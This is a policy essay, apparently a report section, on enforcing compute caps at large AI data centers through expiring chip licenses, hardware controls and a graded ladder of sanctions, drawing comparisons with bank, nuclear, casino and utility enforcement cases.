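Expiry also shifts the political burden from the agency to the operator. To revoke a license, an agency has to issue an order and defend it against the operator, its customers and perhaps the White House. When a chip license expires, training stops unless officials issue a new one, much as Crown's casino license would have lapsed without a favorable decision. The operator then has to persuade them to issue it, and may have only a few days.

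But this advantage depends on how licenses are renewed. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand security circuits each, and each circuit needing two licenses a day. That comes to two billion signatures a day, so a computer would have to issue them. Someone must decide what the computer does when it has no instructions. If it renews every license until an official tells it to stop, the agency must again order a shutdown, and the operator again benefits if the agency does nothing.

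An agency would be tempted to set the system up that way, since an accidental lapse at a law-abiding site would be embarrassing and expensive. Officials might also give in to pressure one renewal at a time. The NRC let Davis-Besse run for seven more weeks because nobody expected an accident in that time, and three more days of training would be even easier to excuse.

The law could require the computer to stop renewing a site's training license whenever a usage report was missing or the operator had turned an inspector away. Restarting renewals would require a public vote by named officials, as the Fed required before lifting Wells Fargo's growth cap. Officials could still give in, but they would have to do so openly.

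If several independent bodies must all sign to renew a license, any one of them can let it lapse, just as any one official can stop a site that isn't yet built. Belfield compares joint approval of training runs to distributing a veto. Requiring every signature makes refusal more believable, but it also lets one slow or hostile agency stop an operator that has done nothing wrong.

In the United States, Congress would also have to override section 558's protection for licenses awaiting renewal. Otherwise, if a court applied that protection to chip permissions, the agency might have to keep signing them while it reviewed a renewal application.

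### What installed chips can do

Nvidia's H100 already counts operations, data transfers and power use, according to Ansari. It also checks that its firmware, the software built into the device, carries a valid signature. But engineers designed the counters for debugging, and an owner may be able to interfere with them through the firmware. The chip has no way to compare the counts with a licensed maximum.

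*Keep the Future Human* is more optimistic and argues that the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version of these controls. This may be true of a fairly weak version. Petrie has proposed a license check in firmware that would use existing security features, though he warns that sophisticated physical attacks might defeat it. The operator of a known, regularly inspected data center would still find it hard to tamper with thousands of chips unnoticed. Intel already sells licenses that unlock features on some of its processors.

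Purpose-built off-switches would be stronger, but Ansari classifies them as still needing research. He cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread. If work had begun in April 2026, when Ansari wrote, the chips would become common sometime between late 2031 and 2034. Most of the chips now at Colossus 2 will have lost their commercial value by then, so a regulator that wanted to suspend training there would have to rely on records, inspectors and perhaps firmware.

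Congress has been focusing on chip smuggling. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported in November that three chip measures might be added to the annual defense bill. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to verify whether exported chips had gone to forbidden destinations, but it would not control what chips in the United States compute. The committee version that Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

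The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate advanced AI chips and a check before a chip could connect.

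Nvidia has started to track some chips itself. It will require companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence monitoring tool (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3 that no company could stop smuggling alone (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). Knowing which country a chip is in helps with export control, but suspending training requires a meter and a way to stop the chip.

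### A switch that others might use

A central licensing system would be an attractive target, because someone could steal the signing keys and issue unlimited permissions, or destroy every copy and permanently disable the chips. Petrie proposes storing backup keys in several places, requiring several parties to cooperate to use them, and giving each batch of chips a different key. These precautions partly conflict, since each backup is another copy that could be stolen. Exempting some uses from licensing would limit the harm from a lost key, but large training runs might still stop everywhere.

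The mathematics behind the signatures could also fail. The public key is built permanently into the chip, so the chip's owner couldn't replace it as easily as software. Petrie therefore wants each chip to combine several methods, including some that quantum computers couldn't break and ideally one that uses no cryptography.

Governments might also abuse the switch. In June, Commerce had to send Anthropic a letter that named a legal basis, which lawyers could dispute. With chip licenses, an administration could let a disliked company's permissions lapse and blame a backlog. Petrie and colleagues point out that rules applied equally to every chip leave less room for this than licenses granted case by case. They would also like authorities to be able to prove which licenses they have and haven't issued. A public log would let a company show that it had waited longer than its competitors. Companies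 will also worry about trade secrets, because detailed usage data might reveal how a developer trains its models.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using chip licensing in a worldwide "Compute Pause Button." Ansari thinks many countries would refuse to let a foreign power disable their computers, and considers this a bigger obstacle than the engineering. The United States could require chip licenses at its own data centers without other countries' agreement. But if chipmakers exported the same chips with the lock included, foreign buyers would have another reason to look for a different supplier.

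## Which sanctions held up across the cases, and a ladder for data centers

A regulator could suspend training without cutting off customers, but it would also need penalties for milder and more serious violations. The table compares the harshest penalty available in each earlier case with the one regulators or courts used.

| Case | Harshest penalty available | Penalty used | Who depended on the service | Substitute? | Time to act | Who could overrule or block it |
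|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC, 2012 | Conviction, then a charter hearing | Settlement and monitor | Depositors and other banks | Not at short notice | 3 months after prosecutors proposed a guilty plea | Justice Department leaders |
| BCCI, 1991 | Closure | Closure | Depositors in about 70 countries | Other banks | Weeks after the auditors' report, years after the first warnings | Courts |
| Wells Fargo, 2018 | Growth cap, with charter loss only after certain convictions | Growth cap | Depositors and borrowers | Other banks, for new business | Over a year after the scandal | Courts and Congress |
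| TD Bank, 2024 | Charter hearing | Guilty pleas, payments, growth cap | Depositors and borrowers | Other banks, for new business | A year after the violations ended | Few, since TD waived court review |
| Peach Bottom, 1987 | Revocation | Two-year shutdown | Electricity customers | Power from other suppliers | 1 week | Courts |
| Davis-Besse, 2001 | Shutdown order | Later inspection date | Electricity customers | Yes, at a price | 3 months of talks | NRC managers, who dropped the order |
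| French reactors, 2016 | Shutdown | Staggered shutdowns for tests | Homes with electric heating | Barely, in winter | Within 3 months | Courts |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, 2021 | Revocation | Ban on loading fuel | Nobody, as the plant was off | Already in use | 3 months | Courts |
| Crown Melbourne, 2021 | Cancellation | Special manager and fines | 11,500 staff and nearby businesses | None at first, a standby manager later | 11 months | Parliament |
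| PG&E, 2020 | Revocation | Extra reporting | 16 million people | No | 5 months after the first letter | Legislature and courts |
| EU and British cloud rules | Orders to stop using a provider | None so far | Banks and their customers | A few rivals | Untested | Other supervisors, tribunals |
| Colossus 2 turbines, 2026 | Injunction and daily fines | None so far | SpaceXAI, its tenants, the military | Permanent turbines, later | 7 months without an injunction ruling | Appeals court |
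| Texas permits, 2026 | Refusal | Temporary pause | Nobody yet | Sites in other states | Paused for about 2 months | Governor |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Export ban with criminal penalties | 18 days of export controls | Users of two new models | Older and rival models | 1 day | White House |

### Patterns and exceptions

None of these regulators permanently closed a solvent business that customers relied on. BCCI lost its licenses, but it was insolvent. A company's size can also rule out a penalty before anyone tries it, as it apparently did with HSBC.

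Officials acted fastest where customers had a substitute, as at Peach Bottom and with Anthropic's models. PG&E's customers had none, and California never went beyond extra reporting. The NRC was slower at Davis-Besse, even though a substitute existed, because its staff thought they needed proof of a defect. So a regulator needs both a substitute for the service and a rule that makes the operator prove it is complying.

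It's easier to stop something that hasn't started, but Texas shows that even this can fail. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reported on September 21 that Governor Greg Abbott had told the state's environmental agency to pause the permits and wait for an audit. Two advocacy groups counted 35 permitting actions by Texas regulators in the weeks after his order, Baddour (2026) reported in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*. By November 17, two weeks after Abbott lost reelection, the agency was resuming its work on the permits, according to Foxhall (2026) in *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*.

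Wells Fargo's growth cap lasted much longer, through two changes of president. *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* reports that its large competitors grew their assets by 18.5% to 141.8% during that time. The Fed kept the rest of its 2018 order until March 2026, when it found that the bank's repairs had worked (Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026)). The Texas pause was among the shortest sanctions in the table, even though it would have harmed the public less than almost any other. Limited harm to the public makes a sanction easier to start, but it continues only if someone wants to keep it going.

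### Daily fines scaled to the site's value

The ladder of sanctions for a licensed data center starts with daily fines, which suit late paperwork and faulty meters. Officials would hesitate least to impose these because no customer loses service. But the fines have to be large. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, warns in *Establish Strong Enforcement Mechanisms for Violations* that nominal fines mean nothing to the operators of the biggest data centers.

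Crown's case supports raising the maximum fine. In *Crown Melbourne Ltd* (2024), the casino regulator VGCCC wrote that a hundredfold increase in its maximum fine had made its actions "a credible threat." At Colossus 2, by contrast, paying the maximum fine might cost less than leaving the chips idle.

A data center law could avoid that by setting fines as a percentage of the value the site loses each day, based on its purchase price. The rate might be 1% for a late report and 125% for defying an order. The $30 billion site loses $16.4 million a day, so the fines would be $164,000 and $20.5 million. An operator ordered to switch off its chips would then lose more by running them than by obeying, unless the chips earned well above their cost.

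### A forfeitable bond

A forfeitable bond is money, or a guarantee from a bank or insurer, that the operator provides before the site opens and loses if it commits a violation listed in the license. Oil and gas companies already post similar bonds before they drill, so that regulators can pay for the cleanup if the companies don't do it. Columbia Law School's *Decommissioning Data Centers* proposes cleanup bonds for data centers and describes some early versions. Susquehanna County in Pennsylvania requires owners to clear a site within 12 months of the end of its useful life and to post a bond for the work. Ohio requires data centers of 25 megawatts or more to pay for most of the electricity capacity they reserve, provide financial guarantees if their credit is weak, and pay a fee if they leave early.

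These bonds cover costs that a company might leave to others, so their size depends on a forecast of those costs. The law firm Taft's *Decommissioning Security for Data Centers and Other Commercial Development* explains that these costs are hard to forecast, partly because someone may reuse the building. The size of a bond meant to deter violations would instead depend on how much the operator could gain from them. In the earlier example, with a $2 billion gain, even odds of detection and a $100 million fine, a $3.9 billion bond would cancel out the expected gain if the company was sure to lose the bond when caught.

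If a guarantor charged 2% a year, the bond would cost an honest operator $78 million annually. After a forfeiture, the guarantor would normally demand repayment from the operator, so the operator would still bear the penalty. The guarantor would also have a reason to check the operator's records before signing. The bond would keep its value as the chips aged. After four years, revocation could take away only $6 billion of the site's value, but the bond would still be worth $3.9 billion.

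No regulator in the table used a bond like this, so the evidence for it is indirect. The closest precedent is the enforcement process that PG&E accepted in return for an approval it needed. Officials might hesitate to keep $3.9 billion over what the operator called an honest mistake, so the license should set smaller forfeitures for lesser violations and reserve the full amount for concealed training runs and continued refusal to allow inspections.

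Operators would also sue. Oracle has sued Wisconsin's regulators over financial requirements for a $15 billion campus where it is a major customer, according to Joyce Foundation's *Fresh Coast Data Centers Bi Weekly Update* (2026). Columbia Law School expects courts to reject the argument that cleanup rules unfairly single out data centers. An operator could more easily challenge a penalty bond, because it could call the bond an excessive fine.

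### A ban on adding chips

The Wells Fargo and TD cases are the best evidence for a ban on adding chips. This sanction suits an operator that repeatedly fails to meter or report its computing. Officials might hesitate to impose it because construction jobs would be lost or because they want the country to have more computing power, but existing customers would keep their service.

The ban should limit total computing capacity rather than the number of chips, because an operator could otherwise increase its capacity several times over by replacing old chips with newer ones. It should also cover the company's other sites, or the company would expand elsewhere.

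A ban like this would hurt an AI company sooner than it hurt Wells Fargo. Colossus 2's power capacity grew by 32% between August and late November 2026, more than some of Wells Fargo's competitors grew in seven years. Suppose the owner of the $30 billion site had planned a $15 billion expansion and expected a 10% yearly profit on it. From the date the expansion would have started running, each year of the ban would cost the owner $1.5 billion in lost profit.

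### Suspension of large training runs

Suspending large training runs is a suitable penalty for missing usage records, a refused inspection or a run above the cap. It would cost the $30 billion site about $6.6 million a day if the training chips sat idle. The order against Anthropic supports this penalty because it covered two products and left the rest of the company running. Peach Bottom's owner had to meet stated conditions before restarting the plant, and a training suspension should also state the conditions for lifting it.

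Officials would be most reluctant to suspend an operator if a military customer was waiting for its next model, or if they thought a foreign competitor would catch up. Those are reasons to keep the suspension short if the operator produces its records.

### Operator replacement

When senior managers conceal information from the agency, it should replace the operator, because it can no longer trust the people who answer its questions. Crown's special manager is the closest model for a first step. At the $30 billion site, a manager's office might cost $25 million a year and retention bonuses for 300 engineers another $150 million. If the agency went further and forced the owner to sell at a 20% discount, the owner would lose $6 billion.

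In a bank receivership, a new operator can take over within days, though this has mostly happened at banks that had already failed. At a data center, officials would worry about handing the site to a competitor or exposing its model weights, and might wait too long for a perfect operator.

### Closure with a planned transfer of customers

Closure is for an operator that conceals a second run above the cap or refuses entry even to the outside manager. The agency would revoke the license but keep the site running for perhaps six months while customers moved. Closure has the weakest support of any penalty on the ladder, because BCCI's customers had no planned transfer and the EU's transition periods for banks leaving a cloud provider remain untested.

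The owner would lose up to $30 billion, less anything it could get for the building and equipment. If the owner kept the revenue from those six months, it would recover perhaps $3 billion, so the law should put that revenue toward the cost of the transfer. Electricity for six months would cost about $150 million at IFP's ratio. The agency needs this money on the first day, so it should hold the money in a fund reserved for that purpose.

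### Three violations at the $30 billion site

The table sets out one possible schedule. The percentages and periods are invented, like the site.

| Penalty | Cost to the owner | Late report | Refused inspection | Concealed run above the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily fine | $164,000 or $20.5 million a day | Lower rate | Higher rate | $100 million in total |
| Bond | $3.9 billion in full | None | 10% at once, the rest after 30 days | All of it |
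| Ban on adding chips | Up to $1.5 billion a year | None | Until inspectors finish | One year |
| Training suspension | $6.6 million a day | After 7 days | From the first day | 240 days |
| Operator replacement | $175 million a year, or $6 billion with a forced sale | None | After 30 days | Special manager for a year |
| Closure with transfer | Up to $30 billion | None | If the operator also keeps out the manager | After a second concealed run |

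A report that arrives six days late costs the operator about $1 million. If it is 20 days late, the fine is only $3.3 million, but the 13 days without training after the seven-day limit add about $85 million. The seven-day limit matters because the operator might be withholding the report to hide something. At Colossus 2's ratio of computing power to cost, the site could reach the 10^27 limit in about 18 days by using every chip at 34% of peak speed.

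Refusing an inspection for 30 days costs a company about $1.2 billion, including the first tenth of its bond. An illegal run gains it $2 billion, so a guilty company would still refuse if that were the only penalty. After 30 days, the company therefore loses the rest of the bond, and an outside manager lets the inspectors in. An innocent company can avoid nearly all of this by admitting the inspectors on the first day.

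For a concealed run, the penalties other than closure add up to about $7.3 billion. With an even chance of detection, the expected cost is $3.6 billion, well above the gain. If the company is certain of the $100 million fine but doubts that officials will impose the rest, a 55% chance that they will is enough to deter it. If it also sees a 5% chance of closure, the required chance of the other penalties falls to about 34%. The threat of closure can therefore help deter the company even if it thinks closure is unlikely, but most of the deterrence comes from the lower penalties.

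Poor detection would undo much of this. If the agency catches one run in ten, the company would have to expect all the lower penalties plus a 43% chance of closure.

### Making closure bearable in advance

Victoria's casino regulator prepared for a closure more thoroughly than any other regulator in the table. In early 2022 it found that Crown, unlike other major gambling licensees, had never had to write a workable plan for handing over its business. It hired an insolvency adviser who would also run the casino if Crown lost its license, and it got the parent company to agree to keep providing shared services. Fran Thorn, one of its commissioners, said the regulator needed this "Plan B" before it could decide either way. With the plan in place, she said, the regulator could be sure that if it cleared Crown, it had not done so out of fear of the disruption (Thorn (2024), in *Crown Melbourne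 Ltd*).

Crown kept its license, so nobody knows whether Plan B would have worked. A data center agency could require a full rehearsal every year. Taking all customers off the $30 billion site for one day would waste $16.4 million of its value, and 100 staff to maintain the plan might cost another $30 million a year. Officials would probably prefer to rehearse with a small share of the customers, which would be cheaper but wouldn't show whether other sites had room for all the customers.

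Spare capacity would provide that room, but it would be expensive. If 60% of the site serves customers, a full backup would cost $18 billion and lose $3.6 billion in value every year. If hospitals, emergency services and other essential users need only 5% of the chips, a backup for them would cost $1.5 billion and lose $300 million a year. The operator could recover some of that cost by running interruptible jobs on the spare chips. Several companies could also share one reserve, as power companies do, provided that regulators didn't close two large sites at once.

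Putting training and public services at separate sites would reduce the need for a backup. In the earlier example, a closure that did $12 billion of damage to prevent $4 billion of harm was justified only by a large gain in reputation. If public services were elsewhere and the damage fell to $3 billion, the closure would be worthwhile without that gain. But operators like to move aging chips from training to customer service, and separation would make that harder. If separation left 5% of the site's capacity unused, it would cost about $300 million a year.

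Limiting the government's dependence on a data center would cost taxpayers money, because an agency might have to keep a second supplier ready for any essential task and test switching to it. If the government spends $1 billion a year on services from the site and a second supplier adds 10%, taxpayers would pay an extra $100 million a year. The Defense Department's move away from Anthropic's models shows that such switches are possible when officials want them.

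Together these measures would cost about $750 million a year, an eighth of the value the site loses each year anyway. Separate sites and a second supplier would also protect customers from fires and software failures, so the risk of closure needn't justify the whole expense.

### Dangerous training runs

A regulator that tried each penalty in order might still be sending letters when a dangerous training run finished, so it should have the power to stop a suspicious run first and decide on the punishment later. A mistaken three-day stop costs the $30 billion site about $20 million. If the run might do $4 billion of harm, stopping it makes sense whenever the chance of that harm is above one in 200.

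The agency would have to notice the run in time, which monthly reports wouldn't guarantee, so it would depend on the early penalties for tampering with meters or linking too many chips. The whole ladder also fails to deter a company if the prize is large enough. If the odds of detection were even, and detection always led to closure and loss of the bond, the expected loss would be about $17 billion. A company that expected to dominate the industry might accept that.

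### Moving abroad

Crown couldn't move its casino and PG&E couldn't move its power lines, so neither case is much evidence of whether an AI company would leave. Abandoning an existing data center would cost its operator perhaps $11.5 billion. The operator would lose the roughly one-third of the $30 billion that went into things other than servers and network equipment, and that equipment might sit idle for three months during a move. The bond and the operator's share of the preparations would cost less, about $3.6 billion over five years.

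The objection is stronger for sites that don't exist yet. A company could save that $3.6 billion by building in a country without such rules, if everything else cost the same. Training, which a compute cap is meant to limit, is also easier to move than customer service.

The United States could refuse to export advanced chips to countries without similar rules. The Commerce Department's November rule on remote computing already provides part of the mechanism. A much wider rule would push foreign buyers toward other chipmakers. A national ladder of sanctions would therefore work best while American companies still make most of the chips foreign competitors would need.

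### Government customers

A government that relies on an operator may protect the operator from every penalty on the ladder. In the turbine case, SpaceXAI has since adopted the Defense Department's security argument. In October, it supported the government's request to pause the lawsuit and told an appeals court that the military "relies on Grok for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict" (Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026)).

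The Justice Department opposed even fines against SpaceXAI, although fines don't interrupt military work. Congress could limit security waivers to penalties that would interrupt a service. A named official would have to sign each waiver and state which task no other supplier could do, and the waiver would expire after 90 days unless renewed. The task could stay secret, but the public would know that the waiver existed. At each renewal, people could ask why the government still had no second supplier.

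This would make protection more embarrassing, but a president who controlled the agency could still tell it not to collect a fine or keep a bond. Congress could make the bond harder to return by having an independent trustee hold the money and letting a court order the forfeiture at the request of a competitor or an employee. The administration would probably challenge their right to sue, as it is doing with the NAACP's.
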